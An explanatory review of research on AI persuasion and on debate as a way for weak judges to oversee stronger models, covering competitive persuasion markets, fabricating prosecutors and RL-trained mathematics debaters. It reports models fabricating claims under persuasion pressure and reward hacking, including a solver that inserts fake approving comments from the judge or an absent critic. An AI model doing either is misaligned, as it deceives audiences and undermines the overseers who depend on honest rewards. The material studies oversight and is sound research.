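The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After measuring beliefs, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

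The second chatbot did some of what an opponent does in a debate, but it had a large advantage because it spoke last and the researchers had already announced that the first speaker was wrong. Two rival chatbots would have to persuade people without that help.

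## Training models to win buyers, voters and readers from a rival

Giving listeners an alternative may not be enough to keep a persuader honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write messages that an audience would prefer to a competing message. The trained models won more often, but most also wrote slightly more messages with unsupported or harmful content. The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

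### Three simulated markets

In the sales market, a model reads an Amazon description of an electronic product and writes a one-paragraph pitch. In the election market, it reads a candidate's biography and writes a short speech. In the social media market, it reads a news article and writes a post meant to get likes. The instructions always require it to stay faithful to the source. Each market has 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

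GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor who hates his most famous role. Each character read two messages, wrote down some thoughts, and picked the product it would buy, the candidate it would vote for or the post it would like. The characters never saw the source.

Both messages come from the same source. The buyers' prompt mentions two products, but the two pitches describe the same one. In training, the same model also writes both messages and learns from whichever one most of the characters prefer. The "rival" is therefore the model's own second attempt, and the procedure resembles best-of-N with N = 2, followed by training on the winners.

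El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) teaches the model to imitate the winning message and the private reasoning that led to it. Text feedback (TFB) also teaches the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages. If a is the source, m the winning message and t₁ to t₂₀ the characters' thoughts, the loss for one source is

loss = −log p(m | a) − λ Σ log p(tᵢ | a, both messages).

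This is RFT when λ = 0 and TFB when λ = 1. A vote applies to the whole pitch, but a character's comments can reveal which part of it worked.

Both methods learn from comparisons in which the same 20 characters judge both messages, so a weak message can't look good just because its listener was easy to persuade. The imitation training in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments did not use such comparisons.

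### More votes and more flagged messages

The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version, where 50% is a tie. The last two columns give the share of messages that an automatic detector flagged before and after training. Qwen is Qwen3-8B and Llama is Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models.

| Market | Model and method | Win rate | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
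|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, RFT | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% | |
| Sales | Qwen, TFB | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Sales | Llama, RFT | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% | |
| Sales | Llama, TFB | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | |
| Elections | Qwen, RFT | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, TFB | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama, RFT | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
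| Elections | Llama, TFB | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen, RFT | 55.4% | 1.7% → 4.0% | 1.6% → 1.7% |
| Social media | Qwen, TFB | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama, RFT | 52.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% | 1.0% → 1.2% |
| Social media | Llama, TFB | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The abstract makes these results look more dramatic. The 188.6% increase it reports in disinformation on social media is relative, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The social media figures all describe one model, but the sales and election figures do not. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases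 in disinformation and populism.

The 14.0% rise in flagged sales pitches is also very uncertain. El and Zou ran the detector three times on each set of pitches. In two of those runs, it flagged the same share of Llama's pitches before and after training (2.54%, or about 26), so the whole difference comes from the third run. The election results are more consistent, with disinformation rising 22% to 27% in all four trained models.

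### What the detector counted

GPT-4o was the detector and answered a yes-or-no question about each message. For disinformation, the question was whether the message added a number, statistic or other quantitative claim that was not in the source. A correct figure from outside the source would therefore count as disinformation, while an invented quotation without a number would not. The populism question was about charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which may be divisive without being false. The misrepresentation question, whose wording follows American consumer law, was whether a pitch encouraged or excused unfair or deceptive conduct.

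In one published example, the posts were about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta that killed at least 78 people, according to the source article. The untrained model's post gave no numbers, the RFT version correctly gave 78 deaths, and the TFB version gave 80. The detector counts posts that contain any unsupported figure, so a model could do worse just by using more figures. In another example, the TFB version described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

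To check the detector, El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand, 20 for each question. Their labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 messages for four of the questions, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. But half of the messages in each sample were positive examples, whereas most of these harms were rare in the experiment. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pitches, that would be about ten in 1,024, roughly as many as it flagged in total for untrained Qwen. Ten harmless examples per question are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%. Such errors would affect the results before and after training about equally, though, so they are more likely to obscure an increase than to create one.

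### Exceptions to the pattern

El and Zou report that harm increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception is Llama on social media, which won more likes while posting fewer unsupported figures. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40–57%, but the model gained almost no buyers.

The trained models also can't have won mainly by adding falsehoods of the kind the detector catches. In the most extreme case, Qwen on social media with TFB, flagged posts rose by about three percentage points. Even if each additional flagged post had won a contest that would otherwise have been even, those posts would explain only about 1.6 of the 7.5 points by which the model's win rate exceeded 50%. The rest must have come from something else, such as better writing or falsehoods without numbers. *Evolving Deception* (2026) similarly found that lying more did not mean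 winning more. When competing bidders had explicit permission to deceive, the stronger models without extended reasoning lied more but won 66% of the time, compared with 80% when their instructions did not mention deception.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education level, income and type of home area, instead of by biographies. The trained models won by similar or larger margins. Misrepresentation and populism rose again in all four models, but election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation on social media fell in three of the four models. Across both audiences, it rose in three trained models and fell in five, so the 188.6% increase is far from typical.

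They suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to almost anyone, while other harmful content may depend on details that only the biographies supply. Chance is another possible explanation, because running the detector three times does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the same model again. The most consistent finding is that populist language increased in all eight trained election models, but this is a change of style and only weak evidence about truthfulness.

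### Competing for preference and disputing a question

In this contest, as in debate, two speakers know a source that the audience can't see, and the audience chooses between them. But debaters defend opposing answers to one question, while these speakers promote the same product or candidate. One of the products is a refurbished Samsung watch. A debater arguing that the watch is second-hand would quote the word "refurbished" from the description, but two sellers of the watch both benefit if the buyer overlooks that word.

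The audience also has a different task from a debate judge, who tries to pick the correct answer. The characters here say what they would buy, support or like. No choice is incorrect, so, as in the political experiments, there is no judge accuracy to measure.

The characters in the audience also couldn't tell invented details from real ones, because they saw only the pitches and not the product descriptions. Software could have compared the two, much as it verified quotes in the QuALITY debates.

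The speakers can't answer each other either, but this difference may matter least, because replies added little in Arnesen and colleagues' debates. Those debates still had opposing answers, verified quotes and a judge looking for the correct answer. One or more of these features probably explains the different results, but El and Zou did not vary them.

The experiment also had no lone speaker for comparison, so it can't show that competition caused the additional harm. It shows only that competition for preference did not reliably prevent that harm.

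### Real buyers and real approval

A simulated audience might have different tastes from real people. To test this, El and Zou showed human participants pitches for 49 products. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the same model's 55.9% with simulated buyers. The statistical test treats every choice as independent, but each person made about 24, so the true uncertainty is larger than the paper reports. Still, the gain in persuasiveness seems to carry over to people.

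It is unknown whether the harm carries over. The detector flagged only about 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misleading, or one or two of the 49. Participants said which description made them more likely to buy and did not check any claims. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on their own knowledge and might punish fabrication.

*KARMA* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that real approval would solve the problem. A reward model built from social media approval made language models worse on both tests of factual ability, even when they had no direct exposure to the posts, so the loss seems to come from what the reward favours. But these tests don't measure whether a model's own posts are true, and the experiment had no rival speakers.

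The two models that El and Zou checked for harm have only about 8 billion weights each. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o mini on the sales and social media tasks, but report only its win rates. OpenAI's training service rejected the election task as unsafe.

### Fabrication with and without consequences

In an interview for IBM's *When AI competes, truth may become a bargaining chip*, El said that optimisation may push models into unacceptable behaviour if developers build in no limits and the behaviour has no consequences. On that view, a model rewarded for persuading should also drift into such behaviour when it has no rival.

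In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to persuade using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model acted as prosecutor. It received a list of evidence and had three turns to persuade another model, acting as juror, to convict. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. When the juror began at 10%, Qwen3-8B raised that probability by an average of 37 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 86 points after it. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

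That is a much larger rise in fabrication than in the three markets, although Qwen3-8B took part in both experiments. But 100 steps of reinforcement learning probably apply much more pressure than one pass of imitating winners, and the tasks and measures of fabrication differ too, so the difference can't safely be attributed to the rival.

In the trials, the strategies most strongly associated with persuading the juror included logical arguments as well as false information and misrepresentation, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining instructions on acceptable strategies, a few honest examples to imitate, and penalties for misleading strategies. The penalties relied on a model that could compare the prosecutor's claims with the evidence.

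A market often has nobody who can make that comparison. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market where merchants could see their rivals' listings and buyers preferred listings with more attractive features. Language models playing the merchants had fabrication rates of 63–80% under competitive pressure, despite being told to be honest. This partly reflects the design, which withheld some of each product's real features and made lying profitable.

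The researchers then lowered a merchant's rating when it received more complaints than they expected from mistaken buyers, with larger penalties for highly rated merchants. A lower rating reduced the merchant's sales and was followed by a note suggesting that it reconsider its behaviour. Fabrication dropped sharply, even though the merchants still had rivals and nobody had checked the listings. Merchants in a comparison group, whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote, kept fabricating. These models were not trained further, so the experiment does not show whether merchants trained under such a penalty would become honest or learn to avoid complaints.

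Competition has a similarly weak effect on people who sell services that customers can't judge. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reproduces results from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. When competing human sellers had no reputations and customers couldn't verify which service they had received, sellers gave customers less than they needed at a rate of 73%. The rate was 64% with reputations alone, 53% with verification alone, and 36% with both.

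## Debates over knowledge and reasoning questions with no hidden text

El and Zou's simulated buyers heard rival pitches with no correct answer to look for. Exam, programming and mathematics questions have correct answers, and models can debate them without a hidden text. The judge then sees everything the debaters see, so the debaters have an advantage only if they know more or reason better. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate when there was a hidden text, but the evidence for such a link is much weaker when there isn't one.

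### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024) ran the broadest comparison, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three datasets, including QuALITY, come with a text that only the debaters can read. Five have no hidden text and cover college-level exams, common misconceptions, very difficult science questions, school mathematics and formal logic. The ninth uses images that both the debaters and the judge can see.

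Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. Each question had two options, the right answer and a wrong one picked at random.

On the five datasets with no hidden text, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. But debate is useful only if it also makes judges more accurate than they are when they answer on their own.

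| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues give less weight to the first and last rows because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The results for the other two judges suggest a small benefit or none. With four judges, a single p-value of 0.037 is not strong evidence.

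Consultancy was also easy to beat, since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the speaker defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right for 84% of the text-free questions. Judges mostly accepted a lone consultant's choice, right or wrong. When an opponent argued against that choice, judges rejected wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. The strongest judge was about equally accurate with or without an opponent, and weaker judges were less accurate with one. Rejecting more wrong answers could still matter in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for an error.

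### Higher ratings without higher accuracy

To test whether more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by their win rates in one-turn debates judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The debaters were the four models above and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the best of four arguments. All five were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, especially on the text-free questions. Judge accuracy showed no clear trend with the debaters' ratings on those questions. It did rise with the ratings on questions with a hidden text, though less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

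Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend less on debaters when no text is hidden. A judge that already knows the answer will pick it whether its defender argues well or badly. This would explain why the right side has a large advantage and why that advantage doesn't grow with the debaters' skill. The judge in this test was also as capable as the best debater, so it had little to learn from the debates, although results with Gemini 1.0 Pro were fairly similar. The debaters' ratings on these questions were also close together, which makes a real trend hard to detect.

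Letting debaters choose the best of four arguments, instead of writing just one, didn't noticeably improve judges' accuracy either, although it seemed to raise the debaters' ratings. This selection method was weaker than Khan and colleagues' because the debater model picked the argument it predicted would be most persuasive, without using the judge's scores.

A later study, posted on an internet forum, repeated the test on mathematics with a wider range of debaters. The researchers took questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs. Seven models, from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debated each other in single turns before four judges. Judges were slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently more accurate than when they answered alone. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more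 accurate.

The ratings in that study also depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 sided most often with GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. A debater can evidently win partly by writing in a style familiar to the judge, and there is no reason to expect that kind of persuasiveness to favour the right answer.

Wrong answers may also be unusually hard to defend when no text is hidden from the judge. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who couldn't program judged arguments about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project, mainly because they couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. A debate without a good case for the wrong answer is a weak test of whether persuasion misleads judges.

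### Retraining the judge

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges were part of the problem. Developers train and test models mainly on answering questions, and weighing two opposing cases is a less familiar task. They suggested training models specifically to judge debates.

Another group tried this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option to set against the right one, and GPT-4o argued both sides. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini to judge the debates. They also trained "blind" versions of the same models on the same questions and correct answers but without the debates, to separate any benefit of debate from the benefit of practising on the questions.

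Both retrained judges were about 6 percentage points more accurate with debates than their blind counterparts. A GPT-3.5 judge that read debates without this training didn't beat the blind GPT-3.5 with any of the debaters. That comparison is a little unfair, since only the blind judge had been trained on the questions. But together the results suggest that debates contained information that GPT-3.5 could use only after training. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, debate helped GPT-4o mini but not GPT-3.5, and the result for GPT-4o was not significant.

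Accuracy also rose with the debaters' ratings, the only such trend in these experiments without hidden text. But the judge had been trained on GPT-4o's debates, so, as one reader pointed out, it might have done worse with weaker debaters because their debates were unfamiliar. The debaters were also different models, and selecting the best of four arguments did not significantly raise GPT-4o's rating. The trend is therefore better evidence about ability than about persuasiveness. Training the judge also required correct answers, so using this method on questions whose answers nobody knows would depend on the judge's skill carrying over from other questions.

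### When every solution is wrong

In the experiments so far, one of the two options was always right. Models doing real work write their own solutions, which may all be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested this situation in February 2026 with programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as the judge. Some debates had two proposers, each with a solution, and others had one proposer and a critic. The judge decided whether each solution was correct, and when there were two, it could accept or reject both.

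In 11 of 16 combinations of models, tasks and formats, judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy. They were equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. Judges who saw only the solutions, with no arguments, were at least as accurate in nearly every condition.

The worst failures came on programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, it was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. In the QuALITY debates one debater always was right, so those experiments could not have exposed this weakness.

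Elasky and Nakasako also tested selection by having debaters choose the best of four speeches while keeping the solutions the same. On ARC-AGI, with GPT-5-mini as the single proposer, judge accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate and fell from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. Khan and colleagues had found the same pattern in debates with hidden text. The smaller Qwen models showed a similar difference on ARC-AGI. But on programming tasks, selection favoured consultancy by about 2 points in both single-proposer comparisons, and the four two-proposer comparisons showed no significant difference. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that selection helps debate on hard tasks because those tasks produce real disagreement. GPT-5-mini already solved most of the programming tasks.

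### Critics that know more than the judge

The same researchers and Goyal then reported more encouraging results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used newer models and only the format with one proposer and one critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition-level mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge*.

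The judges' scores are macro-F1 rather than plain accuracy, because a judge that calls every solution correct would still be 60% accurate if 60% of the solutions were correct. Macro-F1 averages two scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones. Each score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with how often it is right when it gives that label. In the example above, the judge gets 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375.

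The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in debate, in consultancy, where a proposer defended its own solution, and when the judge saw only the solution.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
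| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The researchers count five of the eight rows as successes because debate beat consultancy. In one of the five, mathematics with the gpt-oss judge, the last column shows that the judge did as well with no arguments as it did after debate. Debate beat consultancy there only because consultancy made the judge's verdicts worse. Debate clearly beat both consultancy and no arguments in the two logic rows and for the larger Qwen models on code. It had a smaller lead for the same Qwen models on mathematics.

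One reader objected that macro-F1 could favour debate only because consultancy makes judges agree more often. The researchers responded with plain accuracy figures, in which debate led consultancy by about 11 points in both logic rows, 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 points in the two successful mathematics rows. These gains are smaller but still statistically significant.

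Having a debater stronger than the judge did not guarantee that debate would help. On code, Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the problems alone and its judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 52%, yet debate didn't help. The gap was smaller in the larger Qwen pair, where the debater solved 74% and the judge 65%, but debate helped a lot. Across the original five pairings, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and failed in the two pairings where the critic had almost no such advantage. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, since five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

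Where debate helped in those pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge may have been largely copying the critic. In their later post, the researchers say much of what the judge does is probably "rubber stamping". On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, which both the critic and the judge are more likely to get wrong.

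The critics could choose their side and nobody optimised them to persuade, so the gains don't show that more persuasive critics make judges more accurate. The reader who questioned macro-F1 also argued that the format was closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. A judge that copies an honest expert will do well, but would have little protection if training rewarded the expert for winning.

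### Selecting solutions that survive criticism

Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) describes a way to study such rewards with fewer resources. The researchers used best-of-N as a stand-in for training and varied how strongly they optimised the proposer and the critic. They measured proposer accuracy, the share of selected solutions that are correct. This share can rise even if the judge's verdicts become no more accurate, as long as the judge gives better solutions higher scores on average.

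For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In debates with a rebuttal, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by estimating the probability that the solution was correct. Optimising the critic shifts weight towards the critiques that lower this probability most. Each solution's score is the judge's average probability over the reweighted critiques. Optimising the proposer shifts weight towards the solutions with the highest scores.

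The researchers calculated the effect of different values of n without generating new text. If the N solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), best-of-n picks the solution with rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1 and about 18% when n = 10.

The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; the original ARC-AGI puzzles; and miniF2F, a set of mathematical theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. Sonnet usually got these questions wrong. On the programming problems, optimising the proposer with no critic made the judge approve more solutions even though fewer were correct, which is reward hacking. On ARC-AGI, the same optimisation raised accuracy by about 20 points.

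Adding a critic reduced the reward hacking on programming and Lean. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and ARC-AGI but lowered it on Lean. Letting the proposer write a similar amount of extra reasoning did not produce the same gains on programming and ARC-AGI, though on Lean it worked better than debate.

Optimising the critic or the rebuttal added almost nothing on average. The critic already had instructions to attack the solution and never concede, so it was adversarial before any selection. The method also becomes less precise the more the critic is optimised, and could have missed a small benefit. A follow-up posted in response found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques gave a large improvement, while selecting the most damaging ones usually added little. Much of the critic's value may therefore come from giving the judge several chances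 to notice a problem.

These results show that optimising a proposer for a judge's approval can make its solutions more accurate even when there is no hidden text, and a critic can make this improvement more reliable. But best-of-N selects a solution separately for each question, so it can't teach a model a trick that works on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that reinforcement learning could teach such a trick, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests reinforcement learning on mathematics.

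### Checking a step of reasoning

The judge has to work through the steps of an argument itself because, unlike verified quotes, they have no label it can rely on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, judges in the successful pairings usually did this. The gpt-oss judge worked through the argument in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those with one. When it had a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's case instead of checking it, even though this critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors.

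An example from Arcadia Alignment shows how hard checking can be. In the problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped network with N arms, each M points long, and moves to a random neighbouring point at every step. A program must calculate the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. Sonnet guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) from a single example in the problem statement and used it in its program.

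Two critics tested the formula on a network with two arms of length 1, for which it gives 6. One critic calculated the true answer as 6 and concluded that the formula happened to work in this case. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The other calculated the true answer as 4 and declared the formula broken, and the judge's probability fell to zero.

Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The critique's conclusion is right, but both critics got the arithmetic wrong. The walker needs one step to reach the first endpoint and then four more on average to reach the other, so the true answer is 5. The judge rejected a wrong program because of a false calculation, and a similar mistake could have led the judge to reject a correct one. Running the code would have confirmed that the program gives 6, much as software confirms that a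 quotation is real, but the judge would still have needed to work out that the answer should be 5.

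## Reinforcement learning of debaters on mathematics

Two studies from 2026 used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics problems. In both, a weaker model with fixed weights judged the debates, and the debaters got better at solving problems. In Google DeepMind's study, the judge continued to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the other study, which four researchers posted on an internet forum, the debaters learned to make the judge reject correct solutions.

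These experiments test something different from the ones on QuALITY. Arnesen and colleagues, for example, assigned each debater an answer, so half the speeches defended a wrong one however good the model became, and the outcome they measured was the judge's accuracy. Here one debater, the solver, gives whatever answer it reaches, and the other, the critic, attacks it. Nobody has to defend a wrong answer, so training can change how often the solver is right. That outcome is more important than the judge's accuracy because the solver is what people would eventually use, but the judge's accuracy still matters because its verdicts are the reward.

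### Rewards for the solver and the critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. In it, DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. That was slightly more than the model being trained could solve at the start, but that model soon overtook the judge.

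For each problem, the solver reasons privately and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge does this eight times independently, and the solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic gets 1 − r. The solver and critic share the same weights but receive different instructions.

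The baseline has no critic, so the judge reads only the solution. A third version rewards the solver for matching the answer key, which shows roughly how well training could go with a perfect judge. The other two versions use the answer key only to measure the results.

### Recovering 45% of the gap

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
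| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

To express the benefit of debate, the researchers divided its gain over the baseline by the gain from perfect rewards. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the gap, a gain of only two percentage points. The 45% figure is quite uncertain because it depends on four debate runs, three baseline runs and a single run with the answer key. If the true accuracy with the answer key were 75.9%, the bottom of the paper's 95% interval, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. The paper estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but notes that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

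Finding the peak also requires an answer key. A developer without one would not know when to stop training, so, as the researchers emphasise, what happens after the peak matters more in practice. The solver's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one.

### How the solver fooled the judge

To track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts. Then

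MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.61. If the judge later accepts all 70 correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, the solver's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.97 even though it solves no more problems, and the judge's MCC falls to 0.27.

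In the baseline, reward rose as training continued, while MCC steadily fell and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The decline in accuracy is clearer evidence of reward hacking than the fall in MCC, because it means that training had begun to make the solver worse at the task. The fall in MCC could by itself just mean that the solver's remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

One of the solver's tricks was to write approving comments in the name of the judge, or of a critic who wasn't there. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations became more superficial over the same period, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

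In one published problem, a boss delivers nine letters in order during the day, putting each on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary always types the top letter and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first. Each of the other seven letters might or might not remain, so the solver counted 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive after she has typed some of the remaining letters. If k earlier letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the afternoon's order or already be done, and the correct total over all cases is 704. The solution then included remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts). The judge retraced the solver's steps and accepted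 the answer.

Such tricks also carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the version that used the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap in reward was smaller for the versions that learned from the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

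### What changed with a critic

In debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the baseline's other tricks. In one published debate, it had to find the smallest possible value of a product. It answered about 15.86, based on a bound that the numbers in the problem can't reach, while the correct answer is about 15.97. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that the bound was unattainable, and the judge agreed after its own long calculation. In another, the critic objected to a correct solution, but the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

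Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each batch trained the solver. Training a baseline with the same changes would show how much they delay hacking.

Delay probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. The researchers tested each side against slightly earlier and later versions of the other, because both can keep improving while the win rate stays steady. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, and neither improved consistently after that. Accuracy therefore seems to have settled above the baseline's peak, instead of following the same rise and fall more slowly. The researchers don't know why it stayed below the level reached with the answer key.

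Other kinds of competition did not help. In a preliminary experiment, the judge read two of the solver's own attempts and rewarded the one it preferred. This solver hacked the judge faster than the baseline, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. As in El and Zou's markets, neither text contained a rebuttal of the other.

Preliminary runs with a critic whose weights stayed fixed also did no better than the baseline. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N results, in which optimising the critic added almost nothing. But reinforcement learning might teach a solver to get past a particular critic, and a critic trained alongside the solver could then adapt.

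### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The standard judge could solve two thirds of the problems by itself, so it did not always need the critic. To make it more dependent on the debate, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. They also tested a longer debate in which the solver could answer the critique.

The weakened judge's verdicts got worse fastest with no critic, more slowly with a critic, and most slowly when the solver could also reply. The solver's accuracy followed the same order. When the solver could reply, its accuracy nearly matched what it had reached under the standard judge with a critic alone. The reply had made no difference with the standard judge.

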